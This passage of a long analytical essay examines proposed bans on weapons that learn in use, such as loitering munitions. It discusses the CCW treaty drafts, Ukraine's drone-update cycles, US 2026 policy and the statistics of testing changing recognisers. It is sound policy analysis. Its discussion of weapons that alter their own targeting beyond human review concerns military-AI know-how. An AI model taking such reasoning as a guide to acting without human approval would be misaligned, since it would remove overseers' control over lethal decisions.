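- autonomy, with no human intervention during the whole task
- impossibility of termination once the weapon has started
- indiscriminate effect, so that it kills regardless of conditions and targets
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond human expectations

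The 2022 paper used these characteristics to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. It did not explicitly say that a weapon must have all five, but if one were enough, lethality alone would make almost every weapon unacceptable. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five. The loitering munition has an abort link, so it would fall outside the definition however much it learnt. An army could also argue that it expected the recogniser to find new kinds of camouflage, and that the learning had therefore not exceeded human expectations.

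China's criterion is evidence that a major military power regards uncontrolled learning as a distinct danger, but it would prohibit very little. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate for further work, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

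### How the UN draft treated learning

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiary weapons. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, contains three provisions that bear on learning:

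- It prohibits using such a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in attack as the law of war requires.
- It says that states should ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".
- It says that states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

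The provision on mission parameters is the only one that names machine learning, but it would probably miss the most dangerous case. When the munition learns to mistake farm lorries for tanks, its area, time limit and intended target stay the same, so no mission parameter has changed in the ordinary sense. The prohibition on unforeseeable effects would fit the case better because it concerns what the weapon does rather than its instructions.

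Some participants in the January consultation disliked the word "significantly", which would permit smaller changes without human intervention. In September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material" because he found the old wording ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Like the American re-approval test, "material" fails to specify how much learning is too much.

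The July draft had been more demanding, requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that requirement. The ICRC argued that the requirement and the prohibition on unforeseeable effects together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons into practice. Some delegations objected that the four words were not agreed terms in the law of war. The chair tried to save the passage by clarifying it.

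He failed. The final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September, contains none of the four terms and omits references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but notes that it retains restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war.

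These deletions matter more for learning weapons than for most others. A predictability requirement would have forced a state to explain how it could predict a recogniser that changes in flight. Engineers decide at the design stage whether a weapon can learn.

A provision on mission parameters appears to have survived. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day that paragraph 36(d) did not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. It gave self-protection and navigation as examples. A government could stretch this reading to cover a munition that is authorised to attack tanks and keeps changing how it identifies them.

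### The November 2026 conference

By September, 76 states supported starting negotiations on a binding instrument, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. In October, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament approved a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions show political support but do not bind states.

The convention works by consensus, so a majority cannot impose a treaty. Before the review conference in Geneva, the United States, Russia and Israel had indicated that they would oppose binding rules, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, but WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer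 robots* reports that their effort failed.

The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty immediately.

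States that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel mines. They could probably agree on stricter wording about predictability that way, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and those most likely to build self-learning weapons might stay out.

### Whether learning could protect civilians

Opponents of a ban argue that it could lead to more civilian deaths. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, and that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. Its claim covered autonomous weapons in general, and it offered no figures. Still, a weapon that learns what local farm lorries look like could plausibly attack fewer of them, and one that can't keep learning gets worse at recognising targets as conditions change.

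However, an average improvement can hide serious failures. In the earlier fleet of 100 munitions, learning halved the risk from 99 of them, but the one that learnt badly kept the average risk as high as with the original frozen recogniser. If two had learnt that badly, the average would have risen to about 3 in 10,000. In this example, learning saves lives only if fewer than about 1 munition in 100 learns that badly.

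A ban on learning in use would also let developers retrain the recogniser on pictures of local lorries and release a tested version. To justify learning in the field, an army would have to show that it protects civilians better than prompt retraining does, and there is no public evidence that it does. If such evidence appeared, it would be a serious problem for supporters of a ban, because the law requires commanders to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons, and that duty could then favour the weapon that learns.

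Another reply is that a weapon's goals can stay fixed while its methods improve. Like the argument that learning is mere optimisation, this reply works for flying and aiming but not for recognition, where a fixed goal does not protect the lorry driver.

### Defining and verifying a ban

"Learning" is hard to define in a treaty. A homing munition that tracks a moving vehicle constantly updates its estimate of the vehicle's speed, and a broad definition could prohibit this ordinary technique. A definition limited to changes in a model's parameters would not cover what a language-model agent learns by storing notes. Some states have endorsed wording on "self-learning" military AI in the US-led Political Declaration, but that document does not have to settle borderline cases.

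A definition based on behaviour would work better. Engineers could show the weapon the same set of pictures, under the same conditions, before and after use. If it would attack different objects the second time, its targeting has changed, whether the cause is its parameters or its stored notes. Tracking a vehicle's speed would not normally count as a change in targeting. The test could not prove that a weapon was unchanged, because the chosen pictures might not reveal every change.

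Verification is harder still. An army can check its own munitions with a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if the file it is calculated from does. Matching hashes before launch and after recovery would show that the stored recogniser was the same at both times, but one-way munitions would leave little to inspect. A foreign inspector would need access to the software, but Türkiye has already declared that the experts' text should not require states to share source code or training data. A state could also pass an inspection with learning switched off and switch it on in wartime.

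The difficulty of verifying compliance is a strong objection to a ban that depends on rivals checking each other. It is a weaker objection to a ban that works like most of the law of war, which armies apply through their own orders, training and courts. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, has no inspection system. But states that fear cheating may refuse to join, and those that comply could face an enemy whose weapons adapt faster.

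### Banning all online learning or only learning about targets

A ban could cover all learning during operation, or only learning that affects which targets a weapon selects. The table applies both versions and the ICRC's proposal to the munition.

| What learns | Would a ban on all online learning cover it? | Would a ban on learning in target selection cover it? | Would the ICRC's proposed ban cover it? |
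|---|---|---|---|
| The autopilot, in flight | Yes | No | Probably not, if the effects stay foreseeable |
| A filter that can only veto attacks | Yes | Yes, unless the treaty exempts it | Uncertain |
| The recogniser, in flight | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The recogniser, overnight with automatic release | Yes | Yes | Depends on how well people understand each version |
| The recogniser, retrained by a developer and released by a person | No | No | Not because of the retraining alone |

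The wider ban is easier to check because a single hash can cover all the software on board. But it would also prohibit an autopilot from adapting to a damaged wing, even though adapting might prevent a crash into a village. The argument for prohibition is based on uncertainty about what a weapon will attack, so it gives little reason to forbid that kind of learning.

The narrower ban fits the argument better, though a learning autopilot would still need fixed limits on height and camera angle. The ban should probably exempt filters that can only block attacks, provided that the weapon can safely hold fire and has a fixed limit on search time. It would then cover only weapons that learn to attack things their approved version would have ignored. Under this ban, an army facing tanks covered in tyres would depend entirely on how quickly people could train, test and release a new recogniser.

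## How fast fielded weapons need to change

How much an army loses by freezing its target-recognition software between releases depends on how quickly the enemy changes and how quickly people can respond. The army would lose almost nothing if new camouflage appeared once a year, but if it appeared every few days, a loitering munition might spend most of its service life searching for tanks by an outdated appearance.

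### The case that delay is a risk

Safety reviewers should compare a new version with the one crews will launch until it is approved, but they usually ask only whether the new version is dangerous. Suppose refugees have moved onto roads that used to be empty, and the munition's old recogniser now causes 6 wrongful attacks in 10,000 missions, while a retrained version would cause 2. At 100 missions a day, each week of waiting for approval adds about 0.28 wrongful attacks. The old version also misses tanks, which go on to kill people.

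Evidence from Ukraine suggests that the enemy adapts within weeks. According to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025), new battlefield technology stayed in service for about seven months in 2022, three to four months in 2024, and barely four to six weeks by early 2025. The article gives no source for these figures, and the 2024 figure fits poorly with an estimate from March of that year, when an analyst quoted in RUSI's *UK firm supports Ukrainian armed forces in drone tech race* (2024) put the battlefield learning cycle at "maybe" six weeks.

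Individual changes are easier to identify. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study drawing on dozens of interviews, describes both armies using inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage. In 2022, a Ukrainian team trained models on footage from roadside cameras, but the models lost much of their value when Russian forces withdrew from the north and stopped moving freely along the roads. Russia has since put radio detectors on its Supercam drones, which swerve automatically when an interceptor approaches. Another tactic is to leave drones on the ground in ambush, and researchers have had to build a new dataset, *Z-FPV-v1*, to train software to spot them.

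Slow approval of new weapons also does harm. CSIS found that automatic guidance in the last stretch of flight raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Crews often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS interviewed manufacturers as well as soldiers, so the gain may be overstated, but even half of it would be a strong reason not to delay the software for long. Bureaucracy can also cause delays that have little to do with safety. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a non-profit that helps the Ukrainian army with technology, told The Strategist that a mobile drone repair workshop took nine months to certify, even though the applicants had written the criteria.

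All this makes a good case for changing weapons quickly, but some of it doesn't concern recognisers. Many of the fastest changes are to hardware, and learning software can't make those. *Speed and Risk* (2026), a journal article on adaptation in Ukraine, describes drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to escape jamming, and a technician who had found room for electronics in the hollow core of the cable spool.

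People also confuse deciding quickly with learning quickly. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone firm The Fourth Law, argues in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that enemy systems can decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes or longer. This supports letting software make decisions, but not the need for it to learn quickly, because a frozen recogniser also decides in a fraction of a second, however long ago it was trained.

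### How Ukraine gathers footage and updates its drones

Ukrainian crews stream video from their drones to command posts, and several organisations store it. In December 2024, Reuters' *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* reported that one non-profit system, OCHI, received video from more than 15,000 crews, had collected two million hours since 2022, and was adding five or six terabytes a day.

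Ukraine's defence ministry runs its own training platform, Avengers Labs. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, which the ministry published in August 2026, reports a collection of 5 million labelled frames, mostly from the ministry's combat management system, DELTA. A detection system trained on them was processing more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finding 70% of enemy targets. The ministry did not say how quickly that rate falls when the Russians change their camouflage, which would show much better how often the software needs retraining.

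CSIS reports that engineers frequently retrain target recognisers on new operational data to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but it doesn't say exactly how often. For the Avengers team's models, according to CSIS, volunteers and companies label images from footage to a common standard. The team keeps a separate set of images for checking models, including tanks in other colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Developers train many small models, each for a particular kind of footage, because small models are quick to retrain and run on cheap chips.

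Private companies use the same data in a closed computing environment. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a *New York Times* report, says that around 30 Ukrainian companies do so and that they cannot download the raw footage. Developers verify a model's accuracy before it goes into a drone's control system. Another account of the same report, 24 Kanal's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ*, adds that they then load the model onto the drone's onboard computer. The head of one company claimed a false-alarm rate below 5% in training. It isn't clear what the 5% is a share of, so the figure can't be compared with a rate of wrongful attacks per mission.

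This is offline learning, and it resembles the release cycle for frozen versions. The best public figure for its speed comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train on, and then upgrades every station remotely. Zvook is a sensor, not a weapon, and nobody has published an equally clear figure for a target recogniser. UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, reports in *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* that new training data arrives daily and that a technology can go from idea to real-world test within weeks.

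The drones also appear to carry models trained beforehand. The Fourth Law's Lupynis drone uses a neural network trained on hours of combat footage. A pilot picks the target, and the drone flies the last 500 metres by itself. The Hornet is more independent. Crews launch it towards an area more than 100 miles away, where it finds and tracks targets using a system trained on thousands of hours of footage, according to an expert cited in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*. Neither account mentions training in flight.

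Some descriptions of these drones can make them sound as if they learn on board. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes drones that "memorize" an image of a target so that they can follow it when it moves. The stored image helps the drone follow one vehicle but does not change which kinds of vehicle it can recognise. CSIS writes in one passage that machine learning lets drones learn from each operation, through reinforcement learning and other techniques. This is weak evidence for a self-learning weapon, because CSIS does not specify whether the learning happens on the drone or in a developer's office, and it adds that fielded systems are so far limited to basic recognition and tracking.

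Ukrainian officials who want to move faster still want to test their algorithms. Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, told AP in *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI* that faster decisions were a matter of survival. But he also told Resilience Media that his centre would build simulations to test algorithms on real battlefield data before anyone deployed them.

Human operators currently limit the damage from an out-of-date recogniser. A pilot who sees a tank under a pile of tyres can still select it even if the software misses it. Most AI drones still need a person to confirm the target, according to Fakti.bg, though both sides have used a limited number of fully autonomous ones. As more weapons work without operators, the recogniser's mistakes and the speed of updates will matter more. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), Tsvok said a gun turret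 could work alone if the army knew where the enemy was coming from and was certain no friendly forces were nearby. He was much more cautious about places where civilians might be present.

### American policy in 2026

In 2026, American leaders adopted much of the argument about delay. The Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He wanted troops to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and developers to gather feedback within days and push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

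Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive them. But the strategy doesn't mention the directive, which has its own waiver process. The strategy calls for measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but not of unintended engagements. A programme manager could therefore score well on these measures by releasing a recogniser every week, regardless of any harm to civilian traffic.

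None of this requires weapons that learn by themselves. Hegseth's updates come from developers, who collect feedback and send out a new version. The 30-day target could still cause problems for a weapon that relied on a commercial language model, because each new model might behave differently. However, NSPM-11 later required suppliers to get government approval for material changes.

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. Bloomberg, which reviewed the text, reported in June that the doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The text also says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but it warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not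 select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine's case for speed concerns the time between detecting a target and firing at it, so it is a much stronger argument for autonomous weapons than for self-learning ones.

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September set approval rules to address the concern about delay. According to the department's announcement, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk. They should give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. The memo bars repeat safety reviews of the same system, configuration and use unless there has been a material change. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.

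Counting delay as a risk is sensible, and a time-limited approval would suit a self-learning weapon better than an open-ended one. Other parts of the memo would work badly for such a weapon. ExecutiveGov reports that once one service has cleared a configuration or test result, other services facing the same threat must use that evidence. This saves time if their weapons are identical, but self-learning weapons can diverge as they learn, which would make a test of one service's weapon a poor guide to another's.

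The ten-day legal review is fast by normal standards, but if a recogniser changed every week, the next version would arrive before lawyers had finished reviewing the last one. Somebody would have to decide which changes needed a lawyer, and some lawyers have proposed delegating parts of the review for this reason.

The memo also gives officials more reason to approve than to refuse. They must sign an explanation for every refusal and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work, but the announcement mentions no such requirement for approvals. If they take longer than 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. An official with a worrying test report may find it easier to approve the weapon than to ask for two more weeks of trials.

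*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected copy, dated 5 November, still discourages delay by requiring officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". It removes references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned programmes, including a line about that lawyer's office helping to coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go to the general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The changes do not abolish legal review, and the Pentagon did not explain them.

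The memo covers only counter-drone defences, which include jammers, sensors and guns. Its rules would be harder to justify for the loitering munition, whose most likely mistake is to kill people in a vehicle.

Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations and 7 January for a commander nominee. The command's approved mission includes a promise to "operationalize adaptation". According to the National Law Review, the president can create the command, but the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate proposal for a similar command would give it authority over operational testing. That could shorten the time between a failed mission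 and a tested update, but the people under pressure to field a weapon would also be in charge of its trials.

### When learning on board would be faster

Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage every *D* days, and each change defeats the munition's recogniser until an update arrives *T* days later. The recogniser is then out of date for a fraction *T*/*D* of the time, or permanently if *T* is equal to or longer than *D*. The table sets *T* to 20 days for a slow release, as in the earlier example, and 7 days for a pace like Zvook's. It also includes a hypothetical munition that learns the new camouflage by itself in two hours.

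| Time needed to update | Enemy changes every 35 days | Every 7 days | Every 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days, central | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 days, central | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day, central | 3% | 14% | 50% |
| 2 hours, on board | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

If the enemy changes every 35 days, the middle of The Strategist's range for early 2025, most of the benefit comes from faster central retraining. Cutting the release time from 20 days to one reduces the share of service time a weapon spends out of date by 54 percentage points. Learning on board would remove at most another 3. Its advantage becomes large only when the enemy's appearance changes every few days, and the Ukrainian evidence suggests that most technology changes over weeks. However, a one-day central update is still a goal that has not been documented in practice. At Zvook's pace, the gap between central retraining and learning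 on board would be about 20 points, which is enough to matter to a commander.

The two-hour figure is generous, however, because a single munition collects very little data. Suppose a fleet flies 100 missions a day and one in five passes a tank under tyres. The fleet records 20 examples a day. A reusable drone that flies twice a day would need 50 days to record as many, and a one-way munition never would. Collecting the data already takes Zvook's team about a week, and a lone station would presumably take longer. Onboard learning also needs a source of correct labels, such as a heat sensor that detects a tank engine, whereas people can label pictures from the whole fleet. Training a model usually takes far more computing power than running it, which is a problem for cheap drone chips.

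A fleet that pools its recordings and releases updates automatically would avoid the shortage of examples. It would be faster than central retraining mostly because people would no longer label, test and approve the updates. But much of that work can run automatically before a person signs. If computers need three hours to retrain and test a recogniser, and an official needs another hour to read the results, removing the official saves one hour out of four. The saving would be larger if the approval office were overloaded, but an army could also reduce that delay by hiring more reviewers.

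Most drones can load a new recogniser before take-off, which weakens the usual argument for weapons that learn alone, that a jammed drone can't receive one in flight. A munition that flies for three hours will carry software at most three hours older than the latest version at its base, and a unit without a network can still receive a file on a memory card. Ukraine's main answer to jamming has been putting a pretrained recogniser on the drone so that it can finish the attack without a pilot. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes a military analyst who describes such software as comparing camera images with examples that people uploaded beforehand.

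A jammer can switch frequency or a drone can swerve within seconds, too fast for any developer to respond. CSIS describes reconnaissance drones that search for a clear frequency when the enemy jams the one they are using, and guidance software that keeps correcting its aim as a vehicle moves. Onboard adaptation is clearly useful in these cases, but it doesn't require changing how the drone recognizes a tank.

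Learning about targets on board is easier to justify for weapons that stay out of contact for weeks. An armed underwater drone might wait near a port for a month while the enemy repaints its ships or mixes them with fishing boats. CSIS describes undersea autonomy as a future challenge for Ukraine and gives no example of an underwater drone that retrains itself. A navy could build one that learns from the few ships that pass, but nobody ashore would see what it had learnt before it attacked. The navy could instead program the drone to stop attacking after a week or two and return for an update, though this would shorten its patrol.

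## What tests before fielding can show about a weapon that will change

Faster updates help an army only if it can show that each new version is safe enough to use. The number of trials needed to show this grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls, and when a weapon keeps changing, its test results go out of date almost as fast as testers can produce them.

### How many trials a low failure rate takes

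For the loitering munition, a trial is one mission, simulated or flown, with civilian vehicles in the search area. A failure is an attack on one of those vehicles. If the munition fails in a fraction *p* of missions, it gets through one mission without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent missions with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below *p* once

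(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

The 95% describes the test. A munition whose true failure rate was *p* or worse would pass it at most one time in twenty.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed if one failure occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

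Under the example figures in MIL-STD-882E, 299 clean missions would only support rating the munition's failure rate as Occasional or better. Because the outcome is Catastrophic, an official would still have to treat the risk as High. The programme needs 2,995 clean missions to support a Remote rating and lower the risk to Serious.

A good weapon can also fail such a test. A munition with a true failure rate of 2 in 10,000, one-fifth of the 1 in 1,000 limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 2,995 missions without a failure. A plan that allows one failure in about 4,740 missions raises its chance of passing to about 75%, but requires some 1,750 more missions.

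### When every version needs its own evidence

An army that released a new recogniser every week and tested each from scratch would need 155,740 clean trials a year to keep the 1 in 1,000 claim. At one live mission an hour, day and night, testing the first version would take 125 days, by which time the developer would have produced 17 more. If onboard learning had taught each of 100 munitions something different, testing them all would need 299,500 trials, and the results would apply only to the software as it was when testers copied it.

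Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. If all 52 versions in a year had a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, each would have a 5% chance of a clean test, and there would be a 93% chance that at least one passed. To hold that chance to 5% over the year, testers would need almost 7,000 clean trials per version.

All these figures assume independent trials, which are harder to get than large numbers of pictures. *Learning on the Fly* (Nae, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) reports a drone-vision experiment that used 14,400 frames from four video streams recorded in a single laboratory. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a detector that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. Results from the same flight on a test range are correlated in a similar way. If testers record 3,000 encounters with vehicles on 30 flights, 100 per flight, and results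 within a flight have a correlation of just 0.1, a standard correction divides the total by 10.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 275 independent trials, too few even for the 1 in 100 claim.

### Trials that resemble the conditions of use

A trial measures a weapon's error rate only under the conditions of that trial. For example, if one in ten civilian vehicles near the front is a farm lorry carrying tyres, and the recogniser mistakes 1 in 100 of these lorries for a tank but only 1 in 10,000 of the other vehicles, its overall error rate there is about 1.1 in 1,000. On a test range with no such lorries, the recogniser would have a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without an error.

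Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn against tuning a model too closely to its validation conditions. A weapon validated only in temperate Europe may underperform in the tropics, even if its training covered them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says that a component's scores on technical measures may not correlate directly with how the whole system performs in operations. A recogniser's score on a set of images is therefore only indirect evidence of how the weapon will perform on missions.

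The enemy is the hardest condition to reproduce. Directive 3000.09 requires evidence that a weapon works against adversaries who adapt, but testers can only try the countermeasures they know or can imagine. Even a well-equipped range would not have had tanks covered in tyres until somebody had seen one. Testers also need physical stand-ins for enemy equipment. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the latest annual report from the Pentagon's operational test office, calls for more surrogate air-defence vehicles with the coatings, camouflage and decoys that real crews use.

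### Carrying evidence over to a changed weapon

Four methods let testers reuse some of what they learnt about a weapon's old version. Each method relies on an assumption that may stop being true as the weapon learns.

Regression tests are quick enough to repeat every night, but they are reliable only if the stored cases still cover every skill that matters. If those cases include only 100 pictures of lorries in snow and the new recogniser gets them all right, testers can only say that its error rate on such pictures is below about 3%.

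Simulation can supply thousands of missions, and the test office depends on it. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and says engineers must continuously validate their models. What a simulation can prove depends on how thoroughly it has been validated. The munition's real failure rate can't exceed its simulated rate plus the rate of failures that the simulator misses. If testers fly 299 live missions, repeat them in the simulator and find no missed failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the simulator misses a failure in fewer than 1 in 100 missions. A million more simulated missions won't improve that figure. To claim a lower rate without more live missions, testers must assume that the simulator reproduces whatever the recogniser responds to, and that it will do so for the next version, which may respond to different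 details.

The supply of validated, high-fidelity models is also limited. According to DOT&E, the United States is developing them more slowly than rival powers are developing weapons. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated.

A third method is to run the old and new versions on the same recordings and look only at the cases where they differ. In a library of 100,000 recorded civilian vehicles, the two might disagree on 30, so people need to study only those 30. If the new version wrongly attacks 12 that the old one spared, and spares 18 that the old one attacked, it has made 6 fewer errors overall. But if the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 36% of the time, so it is weak evidence of an improvement.

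Comparing versions in this way assumes that the recordings cover the situations the new version will meet, and that it would have flown the same path as the old one. The second assumption fails if the autopilot has learnt a new route or altitude, because the camera would then have recorded different images. Small losses in performance permitted at each update also add up, so testers should compare each new version with the original as well, as in the FDA's change plans.

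Bayesian methods go further by giving earlier trials partial credit. *From Data to Decision* (2025), the abstract of a short conference talk, proposes using them to combine data from simulation, developmental tests and operational tests. For example, suppose that testers begin by treating all failure rates as equally likely, that the old version completed 4,000 trials without a failure, and that each of these counts as a fraction *a* of a trial of the new version. To reach 95% probability that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the new version must complete 2,994 − 4,000*a* trials without a failure.

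| Credit for each old trial | Clean trials the new version still needs |
|---|---|
| None | 2,994 |
| 25% | 1,994 |
| 50% | 994 |
| 75% | None |

The choice of *a* can matter more than any trial result. With a credit of 75%, the army could field the new recogniser without testing it at all. Testers have to justify the credit by showing that the two versions are alike in the ways that affect failures, and they can't show that from trials of the old version.

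The method is more attractive over a long series of updates. If 90% of the evidence for each weekly version carries over to the next, about 300 failure-free trials a week are enough to maintain the 1 in 1,000 claim, a tenth of the number needed to start again each time. But a version that was much worse than the last, with a failure rate of 1 in 200, would have a 22% chance of passing its 300 trials, and testers would then count the earlier versions' good results as evidence that it was reliable.

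### Forgetting earlier skills

An experiment with anti-drone sensors gives good reason not to judge whether two versions are alike by how far the parameters have moved. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained one detector on three sets of thermal-infrared video in turn. The last set contained almost entirely tiny, distant drones and effectively no large ones.

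After ordinary retraining on the third set, the detector had lost 90% of its original ability on the first. Its ability to find large drones fell almost to zero within the first pass through the new data. The parameters had hardly changed direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.987 between the stages, where 1 means no change. The researchers tentatively suggest that the new pictures didn't require the skill, so retraining gave the detector no signal to preserve it and it decayed without much overwriting.

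A tester who knew only that similarity might have trusted the earlier evidence almost completely. Testing on the new data would not have shown that the detector no longer found large drones, because even a million pictures would not help if none contained one. A handful of old pictures of large drones would have exposed the loss at once. This is a strong argument for regression tests, as long as someone has stored the right cases.

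Keeping old examples in the training data reduces the damage. Nguyen and colleagues mixed in 300 earlier pictures, balanced across drone sizes, and roughly halved the loss. Picking the pictures at random within each size group worked at least as well as a more elaborate method. They ran each version only once and call the results preliminary. At the earlier, gentler step between the first two sets, they also trained the detector to imitate a frozen copy of itself, and it kept 95% of its ability across three runs. They did not test that step without the frozen copy, so something other than the imitation may explain the result.

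Nae and colleagues tested replay more systematically, on a small detector suitable for drones. The detector learnt five classes one after another: three similar-looking ground vehicles, then drones, then people. They compared three ways of choosing old pictures to replay, each with four limits on the number of pictures, and ran each combination three times. Scores are out of 100 and are higher when the detector finds more objects and outlines them more accurately.

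| Replay budget and method | Average final score | Average change on earlier classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, random choice | 61.2 | −11.7 |
| 5%, pictures on which the detector had got worse | 83.0 | −5.3 |
| 25%, random choice | 85.1 | +2.8 |
| 25%, pictures on which the detector had got worse | 87.9 | +3.2 |

With a quarter of the old material available, forgetting largely disappeared in this experiment. With only 5%, random replay performed poorly and inconsistently. The change on earlier classes had a standard deviation of 10.4 points across the three runs, nearly as large as the average loss. Runs of the same method on the same classes can therefore forget very different amounts, and so may the units of a fleet if each learns separately.

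*Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem for radar recognisers that must learn new targets from a few images without losing the ability to recognise old ones. *P-SER* (2026) reports better accuracy and stability on simulated and measured radar data without keeping any old examples, which would suit a weapon with little storage. One of its components helps to tell ships from radar reflectors, and extending it to every class of target is planned as future work.

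These results apply only partly to weapon sensors. The thermal experiment is the closest match, since counter-drone systems use that kind of camera and detector. But it measured missed drones, and its single-class detector couldn't make the munition's worst error, which is to mistake a lorry for a tank. In the indoor experiment, people had checked every label and the new classes arrived in separate blocks. A munition in combat would have unreliable labels, no clear boundaries between tasks, and an enemy trying to mislead it. The percentages could be quite different on a real weapon. The finding most likely to carry over is that a detector can quickly lose a skill that its new data never requires.

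### Who would run and check the tests

The United States has been cutting DOT&E, the office that judges whether its weapons tests are good enough. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the office's testers already lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to assess AI. In May, Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and drop functions that the law did not require.

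GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. Posts in land and expeditionary warfare, which would probably cover an army's loitering munition, fell from 19 to 4 and then rose to 5. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126. By either figure, the office had lost about half its posts or more by January 2026.

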